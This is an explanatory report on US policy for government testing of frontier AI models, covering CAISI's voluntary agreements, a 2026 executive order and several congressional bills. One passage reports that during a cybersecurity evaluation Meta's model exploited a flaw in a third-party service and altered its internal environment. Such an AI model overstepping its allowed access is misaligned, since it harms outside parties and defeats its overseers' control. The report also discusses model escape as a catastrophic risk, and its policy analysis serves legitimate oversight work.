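# Will voluntary federal testing of frontier AI models become law in the United States?

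## How the voluntary testing agreements work

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under several bills in Congress, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. No federal statute requires an American developer to show such a model to the government before selling it, but most of the large developers do so under voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce. CAISI staff test the models and tell the developers what they found. Some members of Congress want to write this voluntary practice into law, and others want to make testing mandatory.

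CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden's executive order on AI that year. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and the office signed its agreements under that name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the work hardly changed, and staff kept evaluating frontier models for what they could contribute to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. By October 2026 the office had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI),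 according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", as MeriTalk noted in *CPSC Names Beth Puchek Chief AI Officer*.

Pre-release testing means testing a model before the public can use it, and the main argument for it is timing. A model that can find unknown flaws in software helps both the people who patch the flaws and the people who break in through them, and after release both groups have it on the same day. If officials learn of the ability a few weeks earlier, they can get patching started before the release. Developers offer a similar reason. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* that testing helps the company stay ahead of AI-driven cyberattacks and other criminal misuse.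 The government also wants to know how American models compare with foreign ones, which has more to do with competition than safety.

Recent cases support the worry about hacking. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that models had accidentally reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations. Meta's model exploited a flaw in another company's service and, according to press reports gathered in Samaa TV's *Meta says AI model hacked third-party service during evaluation*, altered part of that company's internal environment. Irregular, a private evaluation firm, was running the test, and a configuration error had given the model internet access. Models can therefore hack real systems, and testing them for this ability is itself risky if the testers are careless about the test environment.

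### From hand-over to feedback

An evaluation starts when a developer gives CAISI access to a model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026), the main official account of the process, says that developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse certain requests, such as writing working attack code. A refusal shows that the safeguards held against one wording of a request, but it tells testers very little about what the model could do for someone who got around them, as some people do. Testers can measure that ability when the safeguards are off. NIST's word "frequently" leaves open which developers do this, for which models, and how much of the safeguards they remove.

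CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from several agencies, and evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests. The tests require different kinds of expertise. A software engineer at Commerce can judge whether a model writes good exploit code, but judging whether its advice on a nerve agent would work takes a chemist, probably one with a security clearance. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can ask questions whose correct answers are secret.

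For cyber risks, the evaluators test whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. For biological and chemical weapons, they test how much the model helps someone who lacks the expertise, beyond what that person could find in a library.

CAISI gives developers advice. It issues no licenses, and NIST does not describe it as having any power to delay a release. The stated aim is "voluntary product improvements". There is some evidence that the advice has an effect. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both published accounts of concrete security improvements they made after evaluations by CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. The testers and the companies all have reasons to call the testing a success, but the companies' accounts carry some weight because, in reporting the fixes, the companies also admitted to having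 had security problems.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The total includes evaluations before release, assessments after deployment and other research, and NIST did not break it down by company or type of risk. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the total how many models the government evaluated before their public release, or how often developers responded to a finding by changing a model, delaying it or doing nothing.

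### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements, which NIST announced on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company's memorandum of understanding set out how the U.S. AI Safety Institute would get access to its major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

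The second round came on 5 May 2026, with new agreements for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs". The official reason for the changes was to align the deals with Lutnick's directives to CAISI and with America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 policy program, which gives CAISI the lead on assessing models for national security.

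The official announcements don't list what changed in the renegotiation, but their wording differs. In 2024 NIST used the word "safety" in nearly every paragraph. The word doesn't appear in the 2026 announcement, which uses "national security" instead. This is consistent with a narrower remit, though it doesn't prove one, with more emphasis on weapons, hacking and foreign competition and less on the broader range of harms the institute was free to study under Biden. But Microsoft described its agreement as also covering "large-scale public safety risks" and tests of the company's safeguards, and it signed a similar agreement with the UK institute.

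A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the first two as not legally binding, which is how such memoranda are usually read. In 2026, the spokesperson still called the agreements with those two companies "MOUs." NIST calls the three newer ones "agreements," and nothing in its description suggests that they are more binding. CAISI also has a more formal agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, which NIST lists as a collaborative research and development agreement.

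The texts of the agreements do not appear to be public. NIST did not attach them to its announcements, which also omit how long the agreements last and how a party can end one. If the agreements are not legally binding, a developer can leave by no longer sending models, and CAISI can leave by no longer testing them, even if the text requires notice. The renegotiation also suggests that the agreements are not firmly binding, since a new administration reopened its predecessor's agreements for its own policy reasons and both companies went along.

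Meta was the only large American developer that had not joined. Tom's Hardware wrote in May that all five major frontier labs had done so, a count that leaves out Meta. About a month later, the government was pressing the company by email to submit its models, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. Francis Brennan, a Meta spokesperson, said the company was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon". Neither side appears to have announced a signature since. No rule had required Meta to wait before it released its Muse Spark model in April.

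Foreign developers are also outside the agreements, but CAISI can test some of their models without asking. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. This kind of test gives no one a head start, because everyone else has the model by then too. CAISI can get access before release only if the developer cooperates.

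### The second channel: Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a separate route for testing, after withdrawing an earlier version over fears for American competitiveness. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) takes up three pages in the Federal Register and mostly concerns the defense of government computer systems. The testing scheme is in section 3 and centers on the security agencies. Trump assigned it to the Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

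Those agencies had 60 days to do two things. One was to develop a classified benchmark to test the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The label depends only on a model's cyber capabilities, not its size or any biological or chemical risks. A model might therefore pass the 10^26 threshold of the bills in Congress and fall short of this one, or the reverse.

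The other task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition of a covered model. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, nondisclosure and the risk of leaks by insiders.

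Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. Press accounts, including Engadget's, instead described the 30 days as a period before the public release. If a developer plans to give its model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and ordinary customers might wait until November. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered the model for a single weekend would meet the terms.

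Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a law firm's briefing for clients, lists some practical advantages for companies that take part: a say in who the trusted partners are, credibility with the national security agencies, and a chance to educate officials. There may also be a commercial benefit. In section 2 of the order, Trump told CISA to help potential customers (federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities) get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

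Section 3(c) keeps the scheme voluntary. It provides that nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models, so officials cannot cite the section as their authority for such a requirement. Congress could still impose one by law, and section 5 preserves whatever powers the agencies already have under other laws.

The government used one of those powers within two weeks. On Friday 12 June it imposed strict export controls on Anthropic, ordering the company to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic took them offline for everyone to ensure compliance. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House said it had first threatened such controls after learning that an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Axios' *Inside the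 White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Lutnick as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could eventually reach other developers. Section 3(c) does not authorize a licensing regime, but the export controls did not depend on section 3.

The agencies finished the framework in early August. A White House official said that they had met the deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date companies would start using it. Because the benchmark was classified and the framework unpublished, outsiders could not tell which models were covered.

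One detail that got out is that the administration indicated open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron, would fall outside the framework, according to a Reuters report relayed by Samaa TV. The exemption is strange on security grounds. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for those a company hosts itself.

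### What the arrangement lacks without a statute

The government has no right of access to frontier models. It sees a model before release only if the developer agrees, and the developer decides which version to send and how long the government has access to it. Most of the large companies have been willing so far, and the 40 evaluations suggest that their cooperation is more than a formality. But officials had to email Meta, and a developer worried about what CAISI might find could release a model without submitting it first, so the government could miss the models it would most want to see.

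There is also no set penalty for a developer that declines to join or withdraws. Neither NIST's announcements nor the executive order mentions one. The export controls of June 2026 show that the government can hurt a company badly, and a developer might well keep that in mind when CAISI asks to test a model. But the controls are a poor example of a penalty for refusing tests, because they were imposed on Anthropic even though it already had a testing agreement, and public accounts do not attribute the dispute to any failure to submit a model.

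Congress funds most programs in two steps. An authorization permits a program and names a sum for it, and an appropriation provides the money. No authorizing statute covers CAISI, so its funding depends on what NIST receives each year and how much of that the department's leaders pass on. Trump's order added no money. Its instructions apply "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard phrase in such orders, which in practice means that the agencies must find the staff and computers from their existing budgets.

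CAISI itself is the part of the arrangement most exposed to politics. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was out four days after starting as its director. The Commerce Department had picked him for the job, and he had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take it. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. The administration was in open conflict with the company, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk in March after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, also citing the Post, says the department asked Burns to resign once the White House realized where he had worked. A Commerce official gave a milder account to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*,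 saying the department had decided to go in another direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still in the onboarding process when the department chose someone else.

In either version, the department replaced the head of the government's AI testing office within days and without needing anyone's consent. The direct damage was limited. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, announced the three new agreements less than two weeks after the change became public. The indirect damage may be larger. People who know how to test frontier models often learned it at the companies that build them, and any of them considering a job at CAISI now has to wonder whether a former employer will fall out of favor.

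Fall resigned in July after three months as head of the office. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, NIST's director since 30 June, took over as acting head. In October, according to CNA, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the office to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with Commerce. Within six weeks, Jay Clayton had succeeded Cairncross in an acting capacity.

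Congress created Cairncross's old office, that of the National Cyber Director, by statute in 2021, but it has not done the same for CAISI. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that the White House first announced that Kirsten Davies, its choice for the permanent job, would run the office in the meantime. It had to reverse that decision because she could not serve as acting director while the Senate considered her nomination. The office still changed leaders, but under the statute its permanent director needs the Senate's approval, and abolishing it would take an act of Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making CAISI a permanent unit of NIST by law. Until Congress does so, the Commerce Department can appoint CAISI's director, replace him in his first week and rename the office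 without a vote in Congress.

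## What "becoming law" could mean, and the bills that keep testing voluntary

Congress can codify an office or a practice, meaning write it into statute, without requiring any company to take part. People who call for a testing law may mean any of five measures, and one bill can combine several of them. Congress could make CAISI permanent by establishing it in statute and authorizing money for it. It could protect developers that volunteer their models, for example by keeping what they share confidential or by shielding them from lawsuits. It could require developers to submit models to federal tests. It could let officials block or restrict a model. Or it could leave federal testing aside and require developers to hire private auditors.

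### A developer that withholds a model

Suppose a developer with a CAISI agreement finishes a model in January 2027 and plans to release it in March. Its own staff find that the model is very good at breaking into software. The company decides not to send it to CAISI. It might lose its lead over a competitor during three weeks of testing, and it would rather not have a written federal finding about what the model can do.

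As things stand, the company breaks no law. Officials can ask, and hint at the government's other powers, such as export controls. If the company still refuses, CAISI gets the model in March, when everyone else does, with the safeguards on.

A statute that established CAISI would still let the company refuse testing. CAISI might have more staff and steadier funding, so it could test the released version sooner and more thoroughly, but still only after release. The argument for this kind of law is continuity. At a House hearing in January 2026, covered in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Obernolte said it was unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency".

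Legal protection for volunteers would address one of the company's two reasons for refusing. Congress can prevent rivals from getting the test results through public records requests and regulators from using them against the company. A shield against lawsuits would ease the worry that a federal finding could become evidence in court after someone uses the model in an attack. But the company would still lose three weeks, so a developer in a close race might refuse anyway.

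Under compulsory testing, the company would be breaking the law as soon as it missed the deadline, and the size of the penalty would then matter a lot. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act sets fines of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, for breaking its transparency rules, which suggests the scale Congress has in mind. A year of fines at that rate would ruin a company at the draft's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. One of the largest companies might treat them as a cost of launching early, but would find a court order to hand over the model harder to ignore.

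Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, moved toward compulsory testing in October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), she proposed "continuous" testing of frontier models by the government and outside groups. She published principles rather than a bill, and an aide said the penalties, civil or criminal, would be negotiated later.

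If officials could block a release, a company might gain nothing by withholding its model from testing. A drug maker that skips clinical trials can't sell its drug, because the Food and Drug Administration won't approve it. An AI law could similarly bar a model's release until CAISI has tested and cleared it. Congress could also write a weaker law that lets officials stop a model only after they show it is dangerous. The company might then release its model first and argue about it later.

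If a law required private audits instead, the company could legally keep the model from CAISI but would have to open its records to an auditor. The June draft takes this approach. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by CAISI, to check whether they follow their own safety plans and whether those plans are good enough. The IVO would report to CAISI, so the government would learn about the model secondhand, perhaps not before March.

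The five kinds of law also differ in what happens if the developer cooperates but gets bad results, or if a later administration wants to abolish CAISI.

| Kind of law | If a model does badly in a test | If an administration wants to close CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| None (today) | CAISI gives advice, and the developer decides what to do | The Commerce Department can close it |
| Establishes CAISI and authorizes money | No change | The administration needs Congress to repeal the law, but it can let the office shrink |
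| Protects voluntary testing | No change, except that regulators may be unable to use the results | No change, unless the law also establishes CAISI |
| Compulsory federal testing | The government knows, but the developer can still release the model unless the law sets a standard it must meet | Developers still owe the tests, so some agency has to run them |
| Power to block or restrict a model | Officials can delay the release or attach conditions | The power stays with whichever official the law names |
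| Private audits | The auditor reports the problem, and officials may take the developer to court if it broke a rule | Audits can go on as long as somebody licenses the auditors |

CAISI sets no pass mark today, so a model can't formally fail one of its tests. A bill that only made the tests compulsory wouldn't change that. Officials would learn more about the models without gaining any power over them, although a developer might hesitate to release a model if it knew the government had seen a bad result.

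The entries in the right-hand column are also less secure than they look. An administration that dislikes a statutory office seldom needs to abolish it, because it can leave the director's post vacant, stop hiring and give the office other work.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act

On 26 February 2026, Democratic Senators Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republican Senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn reintroduced a bill that would establish CAISI by law. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, in a package with several other bills. The full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

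Neither the sponsors nor the press seem to have given a reason, but there are two obvious possibilities. A voice vote in committee shows that few senators objected strongly enough to ask for a count, but it doesn't secure time on the Senate floor, where hundreds of bills compete for a few weeks. Also, by the end of the year, Republicans were about to take over the White House and the Senate. They had little reason to make the office, which was still Biden's AI Safety Institute, permanent before deciding what they wanted from it.

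The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would give NIST's director 90 days to establish the center. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Several of the 17 functions the bill lists are things CAISI already does, such as assessing systems, developing ways to measure them and supporting red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. CAISI would also examine safeguards against the use of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Other functions have little to do with frontier models, such as keeping a list of occupations that workers should train for and studying weak points in the supply of computer chips. The bill sets no order of priority, so a small office would have to choose among them.

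The bill would also create a program of testbeds, facilities equipped to run tests that others can repeat. NIST would coordinate the program with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, and researchers could use the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The CAISI section doesn't mention the testing agreements. Its closest provision has CAISI assess AI systems "using publicly available or voluntarily provided information". That covers a model a developer chooses to hand over, but it doesn't require CAISI to ask for one. A director could legally publish guidelines, hold the required meetings twice a year and let every agreement lapse. This is plausible because at the January hearing Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported codifying CAISI but wanted it to concentrate on technical standards, which he called the thing NIST is really good at.

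The Senate bill does protect some of what companies share. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which already exempts trade secrets, but officials and judges decide what qualifies. The bill instead exempts whatever a company labels confidential, and only the company and the center may see it.

That last rule could hamper testing. Experts from other agencies now help test models through the TRAINS Taskforce, but they don't work for CAISI. Read literally, the bill would stop CAISI from showing them anything a developer had marked confidential. They could see only aggregated information with the identifying details removed, which isn't much use to a weapons specialist who needs to see what a particular model wrote. The drafters may not have intended this, and a short amendment would fix it.

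The bill poses almost no risk to developers. It gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority, and its CAISI section specifies no funding amount. The October framework from Cantwell, the bill's best-placed sponsor, goes well beyond it, so the bill may no longer be what she wants.

### The CAISI title of the Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger proposal as a discussion draft, to get comments before introducing it as a bill. The 269-page draft covers topics from AI lessons in schools to fraud. Its opening title, on frontier models, includes a section that would establish CAISI.

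Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the Secretary of Commerce would have 60 days to set up the center and another three months to appoint a director. The section lists 27 duties, many nearly word for word the same as in the Senate bill. CAISI would write voluntary guidelines on threats such as model tampering and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. It would also evaluate American and foreign AI systems, track how quickly foreign competitors adopt AI, and license the private auditors. The testbeds reappear in a later title, with the Energy Department and NIST in charge.

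The director would take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. An agency chief without these rights may learn of a decision after others have made it.

The draft doesn't mention the testing agreements either. It requires CAISI to evaluate American systems without specifying how CAISI would get access to them before release. The existing agreements could provide that access, but the section has no provision to keep them in place.

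The draft goes further than the Senate bill in protecting what a company shares. CAISI couldn't publish the information without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the activity it relates to. This is hard to reconcile with CAISI's other new job, which is to receive the auditors' reports and refer problems to the Attorney General for enforcement. A developer facing enforcement would probably argue that the case rested on information it had volunteered, and the draft doesn't make clear who would win.

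The section would also expire three years after enactment. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, CAISI's legal basis would have expired in December 2029, less than a year into the next president's term. The section would therefore do little to address Obernolte's own complaint about administrations starting over.

### The House bill that names the agreements

The draft was split into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The rules on safety plans and audits went into the FRONTIER Act. The CAISI section became H.R. 9363, which Obernolte introduced on 18 June with both Republican and Democratic cosponsors. H.R. 9363 leaves out the freeze on state laws, which had drawn most of the early objections to the draft.

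The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as drafted for introduction, comes closest to writing the present practice into law. The director would have to set up a process for developers to enter into voluntary agreements with CAISI, which developers could decline to sign. Under these agreements, CAISI would run classified and unclassified evaluations of the risks that frontier systems pose to national or economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Because the duty is explicit, the director could not limit CAISI to writing standards without ignoring it.

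The bill has no computing threshold. The director would have 180 days to define a "covered frontier system" by its capabilities, and could update the definition later. This makes sense for a law meant to last several years, since developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. It also gives one official, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, broad discretion over which systems are covered. The bill calls for a qualified director but doesn't set a fixed term or require Senate confirmation. The department could still remove a director in the first week, as it did Burns.

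The confidentiality rules are almost the same as in the draft, including the ban on using shared information to regulate. If CAISI finds that a model a developer has volunteered gives real help with making a pathogen, it can tell the developer and may publish its evaluation. But if the Commerce Department then tried to restrict the model, the developer could argue that the restriction depended on information it had shared in confidence. The ban probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it could also limit what the government can do when testing finds something serious. Neither House text shields a developer from private lawsuits over what a CAISI test finds, and neither does the CAISI section of the Senate bill.

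The bill rules out any regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority for the director, and it would expire after five years. It would also rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June. Members added standards for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and research on explaining how models reach their outputs. They also told CAISI to track trends in AI systems that do AI research without human help. The unanimous vote is good evidence that members of both parties accept a voluntary CAISI, but weaker evidence that they would put much effort into one. By mid-September none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Saxena reports that Obernolte, speaking at a broadband industry conference that month, said the pieces might be recombined into one bill for a vote in December.

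### Why an authorization may change little

The committee put off the question of funding. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, while the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029. Obernolte called the lower figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially appointed technical experts. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he conceded nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, and that Chairman Brian Babin promised to work on the number.

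CAISI has far less. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The models it tests improved enormously over that period. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million covers 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Kratsios told the same House committee in July that CAISI could use more resources, because people who can test these models earn much more in the private sector. Both House texts would let the Commerce Secretary pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, which would help, although the leading AI companies pay their best researchers several times that.

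Even a higher authorization wouldn't guarantee the money, because the appropriations committees may meet, undercut or ignore the figure when they write the annual spending bills. If Congress passed H.R. 9363 and the appropriators then gave CAISI $10 million again, the office would have a legal charter, a longer list of duties and the same budget. Congress can also fund an office it has never formally authorized, as it has done with CAISI for three years running, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

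An authorization can still help an agency get funding. Appropriators often treat the authorized amount as a target, and agencies cite it when they ask for more money. House rules also let members object to spending that no law authorizes, though the House often waives those rules.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the departments and agencies the bill covers. The $100 million Obernolte wants is roughly 0.12% of that. But CAISI has to compete for it with weather satellites, the 2030 census and federal law enforcement, all of which have more support in Congress.

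The June draft would let CAISI charge fees to large developers and licensed auditors and spend the proceeds without waiting for an annual appropriation. H.R. 9363, as drafted for introduction, includes no funding outside the appropriations process. The fees couldn't exceed CAISI's costs, and CAISI would first have to set them through a formal rule, which can take a year or more. Once the fees were in place, an appropriations committee could no longer cut off all of the office's funding by itself. Part of CAISI's income would then come from the companies whose models it tests, but they would owe the fees whether or not they liked the results.

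## Bills that would make testing or audits compulsory

H.R. 9363 and the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would let a developer keep a worrying model away from federal testers. Other proposals would limit that freedom. Their sponsors disagree mainly about who should check the models: private firms hired by the developers, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department or NIST. The FRONTIER Act, which has the most detailed text, relies on private firms and does not provide for federal testing before release.

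### The FRONTIER Act: who owes what

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, sorts developers into three tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer has also had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past 36 months. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies are in the top tier.

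The June draft's only test was revenue, so a company with billions from investors and nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any obligations to the government. The new bill, which the commentary credits with fixing this, does so only for the bottom tier. A developer reaches the higher tiers only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $12 billion and earned $40 million in three years would be neither "large" nor "very large", so the bill wouldn't require anyone outside the laboratory to check its work.

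Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. That works if ordinary models get bigger and the dangerous ones are always the biggest. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

The bill's duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model could contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Help that is publicly available elsewhere doesn't count. The bill doesn't cover ordinary fraud or biased hiring decisions.

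Developers in the bottom tier would mostly have to disclose information. When they release a new model or substantially change an old one, they must publish a report on its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any risk assessments made under their safety framework. They don't need to have such a framework, so they may have no results to publish. They must also tell Commerce within 72 hours of learning about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it.

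A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would explain how the company decides that a model is too dangerous, how it checks for this and how it protects the weights from theft. An official in a new post, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the framework. Each year the developer would hire an outside auditor, who would not need a license, to check whether it had complied with its framework. It would also have to register with Commerce and, normally every three months, send in a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

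### What the private verifiers would do

Companies in the top tier would also need an IVO, the licensed private verifier that first appeared in the June draft. The yearly auditor would check whether a company followed its own rules, while the IVO would judge whether those rules are good enough. The IVO would have access to the company's records, staff and systems, and would have to report at least every six months. Its work would cover models used internally as well as those on sale.

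A company's risk mitigation would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model that speeds up the search for new drugs could therefore be allowed more risk than one that writes advertising copy. There is no agreed way to calculate this. Each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a license, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate.

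Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which gives an IVO a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to set conflict-of-interest rules and to revoke the license of any IVO that loses its independence. The Under Secretary must also revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to be poorly protected, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. However, licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except where willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO that did careless work could therefore lose its business but would rarely have to compensate anyone.

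If the IVO's report is unfavorable, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary would receive the original report at the same time as the developer, and the developer's response, with the IVO's opinion, within 30 days. The developer would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

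The bill doesn't directly require the developer to do what the IVO recommends. The fines in this part, up to $1 million a day for each violation, are for things like failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a filing or misleading the government. A company that answered every letter on time but changed nothing might owe no fine. The Under Secretary could perhaps close this gap through the licensing rules, which must include provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though that phrase may refer only to the IVOs.

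Even if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, no company would be likely to need an IVO before the middle of 2028. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the requirement would apply to top-tier companies a year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its license.

### Emergency orders

If an IVO finds that a model poses an "imminent" (present or impending) catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and internal use. He can also act without a referral, and against a frontier developer of any size. He must consult the Under Secretary, whom he appoints, but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

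The Secretary can restrict a model in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a written finding supported by facts, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed for another 90 each time the Secretary makes a new finding. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it waits until that day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. At the hearing, which his own department holds, he must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If he succeeds and issues a final order on 10 April, the model stays restricted until 9 July.

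The company couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaced it, unless it claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington could then set the final order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. This delay would give the government more freedom to act in a real emergency, but it would also let a Secretary with a weak case take a competitor's model off the market for up to 45 days.

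Each violation of an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison. An order would normally also cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by renaming the product.

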